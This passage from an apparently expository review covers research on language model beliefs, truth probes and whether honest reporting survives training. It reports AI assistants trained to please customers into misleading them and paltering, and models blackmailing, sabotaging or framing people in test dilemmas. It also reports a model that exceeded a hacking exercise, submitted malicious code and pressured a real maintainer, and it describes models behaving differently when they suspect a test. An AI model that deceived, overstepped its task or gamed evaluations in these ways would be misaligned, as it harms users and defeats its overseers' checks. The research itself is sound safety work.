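Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for beliefs in a model's behaviour rather than its activations in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reason that if a model has a belief about something, a single number for its degree of belief should predict how it answers many different questions.

One study tested language models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the models had to say how likely the answer was, and in the other 13 they had to make a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

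The statistical model assigns each case a number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. Each decision prompt has a threshold, the value of z at which the language model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a sharpness, which sets how abruptly its answers change around the threshold. In terms of odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability), the rule is:

odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of the threshold)^sharpness

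Suppose the threshold is 1/3, which has odds of 0.5, and the sharpness is 3. If z is 0.6, its odds are 1.5, or 3 times the threshold's. The cube of 3 is 27, so the language model outputs yes with probability 27/28, or about 96%. If z is 0.2, its odds are half the threshold's, and the probability of a yes is about 11%.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds and sharpness from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The concordance between predictions and answers was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the strongest language models, and weaker models were much less predictable. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so 0.5 is again chance.

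Other results support treating z as a belief. Some prompts posed the same decision in different words. Acting when the probability exceeds 1/3 is equivalent to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one, and to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest models used nearly the same threshold in every version, whereas weaker ones often had a higher threshold for betting. For the strongest models, the predictions also stayed accurate on a domain and a style of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the rule. Simply asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

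Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. A model that told people what they wanted to hear but bet on what it expected would need two numbers, one for its statements and one for its bets. In these three domains, the strongest models' stated probabilities and decisions seem to come from the same estimate. But the prompts did not make the truth conflict with what an evaluator would accept.

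The method also can't rule out a model that consistently acts on a proxy. Let z be the successor's estimate of the chance that the engineer will conclude the code is safe. If the successor bases its probabilities, bets and recommendations on z, then z predicts them all, and adding a second number wouldn't improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder check whether a model's answers contain information about the real outcome beyond what z captures. The successor would pass this check too, because its answers depend only on z.

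A model that relied on the engineer's conclusion for everything would arguably share her beliefs, and its wrong verdicts would be honest mistakes. Smolin and Wilder discuss an interpretationist view of belief that supports this argument. On that view, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if they predict its actions well enough, assuming the system is rational. A more worrying successor would act on the engineer's conclusion in every situation that researchers test, and on the truth in some other situation. No fixed set of prompts can rule that out. Researchers could look inside the model for a separate representation of the truth and test whether it affects any behaviour that the prompts missed.

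### Why similarity does not fix what a state represents

Suppose a certain state in your brain becomes active whenever you see a dog. In poor light, a horse sometimes activates it too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what makes this state represent dogs, so that activating it for a horse is a mistake, rather than "dog or badly lit horse". This is called the disjunction problem, and we can't answer it from the correlation, because the state correlates even better with the second description.

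Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that measures of representational convergence have the same problem because they compare patterns of correlation. If two models both have a state that becomes active for dogs and badly lit horses, the states match perfectly, but the match doesn't show what either state represents. Landau and Keren are disputing the claim that models are converging on reality itself, but their argument applies equally to a translated truth direction. If it is unclear whether the original direction represents safety or the engineer's approval, a perfect translation will be just as ambiguous.

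One response is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. If the brain state exists because it helped animals respond to dogs, then its response to the horse is an error. On the classical version of this theory, functions come from evolution, and neural networks have no evolutionary history. A related difficulty arises in Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate has the same internal organisation as the person but did not evolve, so on the classical theory its states represent nothing. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and feedback, and what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

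On the functional account, how to read the code reviewers' states depends partly on why training preserved them. Training might have preserved a state because it helped predict crashes, which favours reading it as safety, or because it helped predict what raters would approve, which favours reading it as approval. Concept geometry doesn't show why training preserved a state or how the network uses it. The functional account is also limited, because if safety and approval coincided throughout training, the history may not favour either reading. Researchers could then show the successor a program that the engineer approved, along with a log of the program crashing, and see whether the state changes and how the rest of the network responds. Landau and Keren likewise recommend tracing how a model's components interact as it performs a task.

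### Whose belief it is

All of this assumes that there is one believer. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three candidates from the philosophical literature: the network itself (its trained weights), the network in a particular conversation, and a persona, or character, that the network adopts.

They tested the first two with DeepSeek V3.2 and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each case, a model wrote several independent passages of reasoning, and they asked it for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in its answers to a given case came from which passage it had written. Answers that followed one passage still helped predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same passage were generally better predictors. What looks like belief is therefore partly a property of the network and partly formed during the conversation.

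A probe reading therefore needs to come from the same conversation as the model's report, at the point where the model gives its verdict. Suppose the successor first expects a program to be safe, then reasons its way to the opposite conclusion and reports that the program is unsafe. An engineer who took the reading before the model reasoned would see a mismatch and might suspect a lie, although the model had only changed its mind.

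Personas make the question harder. The network that played along with Alice could also work as an ordinary assistant, and the two characters would disagree about companies. If beliefs belong to personas, engineers could read a belief accurately with a probe and still attribute it to the wrong character. To judge whether the code reviewer is honest, they would need to know what the persona giving the verdict believes, and further training could change which persona that is. Herrmann and Levinstein set no standard for how a model's beliefs should persist while training changes its weights.

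## Training experiments that separate what is represented from what is reported

Steps 4 and 5 of the argument for trusting the successor concern the effects of training, so researchers can test them by measuring what a model reports and what it represents before and after training. If training can change the reports without changing the representations, shared concepts can't guarantee honest reports.

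### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made this comparison with two language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, each playing a shopping assistant. The assistant's prompt listed the features of three products, but the customer could see only the prices and had to ask which products had a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Liang and colleagues varied what the prompt stated about the cheapest product and recorded whether the assistant claimed that product had the feature.

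They tested each model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models came from an earlier paper by much the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for both the customers and the human raters. It compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with the better service, before any customer could find out whether the product was suitable. The training set had 10,000 of these comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

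| What the prompt stated about the feature | Assistant claims it is there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| absent or unsuitable | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B's rates rose in the same way, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the prompt didn't specify the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent or unsuitable. In Llama-3-8B, the association between the facts in the prompt and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The assistant was still less likely to claim a feature that the prompt ruled out, but a customer could learn much less from its claims.

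Some of the misleading answers weren't false. In one case, the customer needed an OLED television, but the prompt didn't specify the screen type of either set. Before training, the assistant said so. Afterwards, it answered that both sets "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. It became more common after training, and the estimated harm to the customer from each instance nearly doubled. A model can palter without asserting anything it disbelieves, so it could meet the thin definition of honesty and still mislead the engineers who rely on it.

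### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, which he defined as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Liang and colleagues turned this into a number. Let p be the probability that a model gives to a statement, and let y be 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. If r is the correlation between p and y over many statements, then:

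Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Suppose the code reviewer considers four statements of the form "this program is safe" and has the same beliefs before and after some further training:

| Belief that the program is safe | Claim before | Claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true | true |
| 0.8 | true | false |
| 0.2 | false | true |
| 0.1 | false | false |

The correlation r is the average belief behind the "true" claims minus the average behind the "false" ones, divided by the standard deviation of the beliefs (0.354) and multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of "true" claims. Here q is 0.5, so the last factor is also 0.5. Before the training, the averages are 0.85 and 0.15, so r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. The training leaves the beliefs unchanged but moves the averages to 0.55 and 0.45, so r falls to about 0.14 and the index rises to about 0.86.

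In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues found that the index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after reinforcement learning. They concluded that the training had left the model "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than it had confused the model about them.

The index measures association, not honesty. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an index near 0, although the sign of r would reveal this. The index can also rise when a model lowers its threshold for claiming something. If the reviewer claimed that the first three programs were safe and the last one wasn't, its claims would still follow its beliefs, with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, but the index would be 0.35. A lower threshold could explain part of the rise in the shopping experiment, where claims increased most for features the model thought unlikely. This would still be dishonest, since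 the model would be telling customers that a product had a feature it thought the product probably lacked.

Liang and colleagues also report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a separate set of advice scenarios. These say little about either model. The test included only scenarios with an unfavourable truth, so a well-informed model's beliefs would hardly vary, and there would be little for its claims to correlate with even if it were honest. (The correlations printed next to these values, −0.48 and −0.13, don't match them either. They would give 0.52 and 0.87.)

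A more basic limitation is how the experiment measures belief. Liang and colleagues put each question to the model in multiple-choice form and used the probability of its first token, the first fragment of text in its response. That probability is itself an output, so the experiment compares a multiple-choice answer with a conversational one from the same network and shows that training made them diverge. This may be enough to establish a gap between belief and statement under Ren and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief, but it doesn't identify an internal belief state. Smolin and Wilder's results also give less reason to attribute stable beliefs to weak models, and both assistants are small models from 2023 and 2024. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can detach a model's claims from the facts available to it, but not how far current post-training does so.

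### The same starting model with better-informed feedback

*RLHS* also runs the reverse experiment, training the same starting models in the same shop but with delayed feedback. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer's purchase and whether the product met the customer's needs before rating the conversation. The idea is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and an assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Exaggerating can't change the simulated outcome, because the simulation uses the product's actual features.

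The two kinds of feedback had opposite effects on what Llama-2-7B reported. In one conversation, the customer wanted an 8K television and none of the three had that resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the model trained on delayed ratings answered that none did. Immediate ratings also made customers' satisfaction rise as their actual benefit fell, eventually below what they would have got by buying nothing, whereas delayed ratings raised both. The effects extended beyond shopping, as immediate ratings lowered the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from its starting level and delayed ratings raised it.

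The result in these real networks matches the toy example. Both versions started with the same weights, and so with the same representations, and the feedback determined what they learned to report. An engineer who had examined only the starting model could not have predicted which kind of reports training would produce.

Delayed feedback works only if someone can observe or simulate the outcome, and the engineers can do neither for the programs that worry them most. It is also unclear whether honesty trained this way would survive later training.

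### How deeply a model holds a belief

Multiple-choice probabilities are a weak measure of belief, and researchers have developed more demanding ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and then tested how deeply the model believed them. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

Slocum and colleagues looked for three properties. Generality means the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness means the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny. To test this, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The third property is that the model represents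 the fact internally the same way it represents things it learned in the ordinary way. They tested this with truth probes.

A convincing prompt gave the model two of these properties. The model used the false fact in related tasks, and a standard truth probe classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. But the model often dropped the claim when Slocum and colleagues challenged it. A truth probe can therefore indicate a belief that the model would abandon after a few sentences of argument.

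It worked better to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, from a world in which the fact was true. Most facts implanted this way survived the challenges, and the standard probe classified them as true. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. For one such fact, the model's apparent belief depended on the task. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

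Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, using a mixture of implanted and natural facts, to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. It found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe could separate, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that difference.

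### Role-play and changes of worldview

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used similar tests to compare three kinds of training. They chose 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the persona would have believed. Darwin's included the claim that light waves travel through an invisible ether.

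In persona fine-tuning, a model learns from 300 questions answered in character. Character training starts with a short description of a character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers in that character over its ordinary ones, and then trains it on descriptions of itself written in character.

The third kind of training produces emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave toxic answers to ordinary questions. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), about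 20% of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated prompts became misaligned, and about 50% of GPT-4.1's. Researchers made up to 50% of a smaller model's answers misaligned without any further training, by adding a single direction to its activations. That model evidently already had most of what it needed to behave this way. Sturgeon and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice.

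They measured each change with truth probes on a common scale. If a probe gives a statement the score s, and F and T are its average scores for known false and true statements, the position of the statement is:

(s − F) / (T − F)

On this scale, a typical falsehood is at 0 and a typical truth is at 1. If F is −2 and T is 3, a statement with a score of −1 is at 0.2. Training that raises its score to 0 moves it by 0.2, to 0.4. Fine-tuning can change the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe and a new scale for each fine-tuned model.

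For the behavioural tests, they put a false claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. They then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
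|---|---|---|---|
| persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model reported but hardly moved its truth representation. The model answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time. When challenged, it gave up most of the false claims, often while staying in character, but it defended 64.9% of the claims that were true both in the persona's time and now. The probe and the behaviour agreed to some extent on individual statements. The model defended about 7% of false claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

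This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that reports can change while the truth representation stays in place. It isn't evidence of deception, because the prompt told the model to play a part. But a model that reviews code could also learn to play a part, such as a colleague who reassures everyone, and its truth representation would not reveal this.

The other two rows are harder to interpret because the shifts aren't measured in the same way. The figure of 0.28 covers only the two kinds of falsehood that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average shift across all 13 kinds of statement that Sturgeon and colleagues tested was about 0.11. The figure for character training, taken from layer 30, is how much further the persona's beliefs moved than other false statements on similar topics. At around that layer, a probe fitted on plain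 text did no better than chance on the same kinds of statement in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe did work in chat format, the corresponding figure was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning. Character training therefore seems to change what a model represents as true more than persona fine-tuning does, but how it compares with emergent misalignment is less certain.

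The behavioural rates for emergent misalignment cover all 13 kinds of statement, including plain facts such as which city is the capital of France. On plain facts, the truth representation moved by only 0.01, yet the model defended false claims at high rates. A general tendency to defend its claims doesn't alone explain this, since it defended only 35% of true statements. The probe suggests that the model didn't believe the falsehoods, even though standing by a claim and reasoning from it would normally count as believing it. Even in the model whose representations changed most, its reports changed more than the measured change in what it represented as true could account for.

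The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples (7,049) as for the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model.

### When the truth direction itself moves

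Training can also change the truth direction, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse an old probe. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the direction in each fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B with the one in the original model:

| Training | Layer | Cosine similarity to the original truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| persona fine-tuning | 30 | 0.97 |
| persona fine-tuning | 56 | 0.82 |
| emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 |
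| character training | 56 | 0.40 |

They contrast the 0.97 for persona fine-tuning with the 0.58 for emergent misalignment, but those figures come from different layers. At layer 56, the gap is smaller, and character training turned the direction the most. In two smaller Qwen models, the similarities after emergent misalignment were 0.49 and 0.35. Du and colleagues' finding that post-training preserved the truth direction therefore doesn't hold for every kind of training.

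An old probe can still be useful despite a low cosine similarity, as Ying and colleagues' comparison of truth directions showed. The original model's probe, with its original scale, measured a larger shift in the misaligned model than the new probe did (0.48 against 0.29 for denials of atrocities). After character training, the old probe found a gap of only 0.04 at layer 56, where the new one found 0.201. But when Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction and recalculated F and T from the trained model's activations, the gap was 0.39. Most of the problem came from a change in the scores for true and false statements rather than a failure of the direction.

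As a precaution with the code reviewers, engineers could reset the old probe's scale after each round of training by running the model on programs whose safety they already know, including some that fool people.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that an honesty direction taken from a model can remain useful after further training has changed the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on MASK, Ren and colleagues' benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty direction from the original raised the score to 79.4%. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment does not rotate that direction, but the experiment can't establish this, so it need not contradict the finding that emergent misalignment turns the truth direction. If the old and new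 directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, a step along the old one would still move the activations 58% as far along the new one, and a strong enough push could have the same effect. A direction for honest behaviour may also differ from one that separates true statements from false.

### Training a model to state what it represents as false

Developers sometimes need to teach a model a new fact that conflicts with what it has learned. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied what happens when the model learns to state the new fact without accepting it. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, using several datasets that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd.

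After training, the model gave wrong answers in free responses but still assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in multiple-choice form. The more absurd the training answers had been, the less clearly the truth probe separated answers of that kind from correct ones. Liang and colleagues measured belief by multiple-choice probabilities, and Sturgeon and colleagues relied on truth probes. If these two measures can give different results for the same model, an experiment that uses only one can't show whether a belief has changed.

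The model became more misaligned on unrelated questions as the training answers became more absurd. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events. They trained the model either on data generated under an instruction to assert the false version and never admit it was false, or on data coherently describing a world in which that version was true. All the models asserted the false version. Among those trained on the instructed data, misalignment was highest where the truth probe still favoured the true version most strongly. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, though one fact, about Pluto, did not fit the pattern. Training on the coherent data led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts,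 and the probe usually favoured the false version afterwards.

Twelve facts in one model can't show that the conflict between statement and representation causes the misalignment, and the two kinds of data also differ in style. But the pattern is a reason for caution when updating a successor. If the company trains its code reviewer to call a library safe while the model still represents it as unsafe, the training might make the model's reports on unrelated programs less trustworthy, in addition to producing the intended false report. The developers' data filters might miss the problem, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets.

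## Studies of whether honest reporting survives into the next model

Even if the older code reviewer is honest, its successor must still learn how to report. It can start from the older model's weights, imitate that model's answers, be trained on a written description of how to behave, or receive new feedback on its own answers. Developers usually combine these methods, and shared concepts contribute something different to each.

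### What each route passes on

A successor that starts from the older model's weights inherits both its concepts and whatever connects those concepts to its reports. The honest and dishonest runs in the gradient-descent example had the same concepts and differed only in their starting weights.

Training a successor to imitate an older model can favour dishonest reports even when the older model is honest. Suppose the older reviewer sincerely gives the wrong verdict on 10 of the 100 programs used for training, and its mistakes follow a pattern. The successor knows the right verdict on all 100. It would match 90 of the older model's answers by reporting what it believes, but all 100 by predicting what the older model would conclude. Training therefore favours an evaluation simulator, a model that reports what its evaluator would conclude, with the older model as the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues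 call this the case of learnable mistakes. Shared concepts may make the problem worse by making the older model's mistakes easier for the successor to predict.

Concepts matter most for a written specification, because a model needs some concept of honesty to understand an instruction to be honest. If two models share that concept, the same document should mean much the same to both, but a model can understand an instruction without following it.

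When a model is trained on new feedback, the shared concepts affect what it learns most easily. For example, a model that represents the truth more strongly than the engineer's opinion may more easily learn to report the truth. But the feedback can override this influence. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants started with identical weights and learned to give opposite reports.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

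Research on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, tests whether a disposition can transfer with the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982" without mentioning cats. A second model, the student, trains on these numbers. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

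Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The trait generally did not pass from teacher to student unless both had started from the same base model weights.

Shared concepts can't easily explain this pattern. Any two capable language models have a concept of a cat, and the similarity studies suggest that they place it near many of the same other concepts. If that were enough to pass on a preference for cats, a teacher from one model family should have influenced a student from another. The number sequences also have no obvious connection with cats, so the student can't have learned the preference from their meaning.

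Shared weights offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. Its liking for cats is u, and some feature of the numbers it writes is u + v. Training the teacher to like cats raises u to 1, which also raises the number feature to 1. The student starts with both weights at zero and learns only to match the teacher's number feature. Both weights affect that feature equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats.

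Suppose that another model's liking for cats is also u, but its number feature is v − u. Matching the same numbers takes it to u = −0.5 and v = 0.5, so it comes to dislike cats. The outcome depends on how the weights link cats to numbers, not on how either model represents cats. In a real network, that link depends on the values of all the weights.

The same reasoning works for larger models, as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J contain the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ. Training the student on those outputs for one step with a squared-error loss moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that movement with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The argument requires J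 to be the same for both models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) bases its account on the fact that identical starting weights give the teacher and student identical derivatives.

### Transfer between different models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it does not, although shared starting weights can make a large difference. Their experiments mostly used 160-million-parameter Pythia models, for which they could vary the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately.

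Each student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, while control students trained on numbers from a model without one. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and how far those students typically exceeded their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
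|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every row, and also between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But it was strongest by far when teacher and student were the same pretrained model. Sharing only the random weights from which pretraining began was much less effective. In OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model, 3.4 for models that shared the pretraining text, and 2.1 for models that shared only the initial random weights. The pretrained weights therefore matter most, and a successor inherits them if developers make it by fine-tuning the older model.

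Tang and colleagues also studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a text and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training. With this method, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from different families.

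This is probably because the signal is no longer hidden. A teacher with a preference for bears gives more probability to words about bears, even when the text doesn't mention them, and the student is trained on those probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, and removed the animal names from the comparison. Transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes. A successor with new weights could therefore still acquire an older model's habits through this kind of training, but mostly because the two models use the same words for the same things.

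A preference for an animal is also very different from honesty. A teacher that loves owls favours them and also has the concept of an owl unusually active. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with such teachers can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. The difference is crucial for honesty, because a successor could mention honesty more often without being any more honest.

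The same paper summarises evidence that prompting the teacher works roughly like adding a steering direction to its activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Two models that share concept geometry may each have a corresponding direction for "loves cats". But numbers can carry the preference from one model to the other only if the two directions also affect the numbers each model writes in similar ways, which shared concept geometry doesn't guarantee.

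### Training that lasts and generalises

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how to train good behaviour that extends beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they measured harmful actions rather than honesty, but they faced the same two problems of making a disposition general and making it last. Their main tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such harmful actions in 22% of cases.

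They first trained it on about 10,000 closely matching dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

A very different dataset worked about as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

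Kutasov and colleagues taught the constitution more directly, by training a base model on documents about it mixed with stories of AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Of the four routes, this one depends least on inherited weights, because developers can train a successor on the same documents even if they pretrain it from scratch.

To see whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage. This is good evidence for step 5, but the test was favourable because the reinforcement learning was meant to make the models less harmful. The result doesn't show that honesty would survive training that rewarded the model for pleasing customers.

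Two other results suggest that a model can learn what good behaviour looks like without fully adopting it. After developers trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Models that had learned the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model had not completely identified with the Claude character, and the difference between the answers remained in Opus 4.5. If the code reviewer had a similar gap, it could accurately describe what an honest reviewer would conclude and report something else as its own conclusion.

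### Honesty across released versions

Comparing successive released models shows the combined effect of all the routes. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark suits this comparison because it scores honesty separately from accuracy. In each of 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues use one prompt to pressure the model to make a false claim, for instance in a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and treat those answers as the model's belief. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent.

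Across 27 models from five families, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The rise in accuracy fits what the convergence hypothesis predicts about beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect more honest reports. The models differed in their post-training, so the result doesn't show that scale makes models dishonest. Ren and colleagues think post-training and other design choices probably explain the differences in honesty.

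The headline score can mislead because it is the percentage of examples on which the model does not lie, so evasive answers count the same as honest ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% because it lied on 26.6% of examples, but no model in the main comparison gave a clearly honest answer more than 46% of the time. A successor could improve its score by evading more questions, which would be little use to an engineer who needs a verdict.

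Later Claude models have scored much higher on MASK, though the scores have not risen steadily. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports on its models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%. Both were below an earlier high of 95.4%, which Claude Mythos Preview then matched.

Honesty then declined again in at least one respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys instructions to say things it knows are false, if it judges that doing so would cause little harm. But it is also less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. A single honesty score would not show such opposite changes. A code reviewer, for example, could become more reliable about whether it had run its tests but less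 reliable about whether the program had passed them.

Scores like these can't show which route was responsible, because developers may change the starting weights, the training data, the specification and the feedback between versions. Ren and colleagues also did not measure how similar the models' concepts were. Researchers could adapt Tang and colleagues' method of varying one shared property at a time by training several successors that differ in only one route, then measuring concept similarity and honesty in each.

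### When newer models recognise the test

A successor may also do better because it recognises that it is being tested. The clearest example concerns harmful actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model went beyond the exercise and targeted real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

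In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would do the same. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't try, why not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
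| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look far better behaved. But Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), while the newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

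Suspicion of being tested could by itself greatly lower a model's measured attack rate. Suppose two versions of a model would both attack in 60% of the cases they believe are real, and never in those they suspect are tests of alignment. If the older version suspects a test 2% of the time and the newer one 95% of the time, their measured attack rates are 58.8% and 3%, despite identical dispositions. The newer version would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs for suspicion alone to lower the rate to 0.3%. Real improvement may well account for part of such a large drop, but we can't tell from the measurements how much.

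Suspicion can also bias results the other way, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret.

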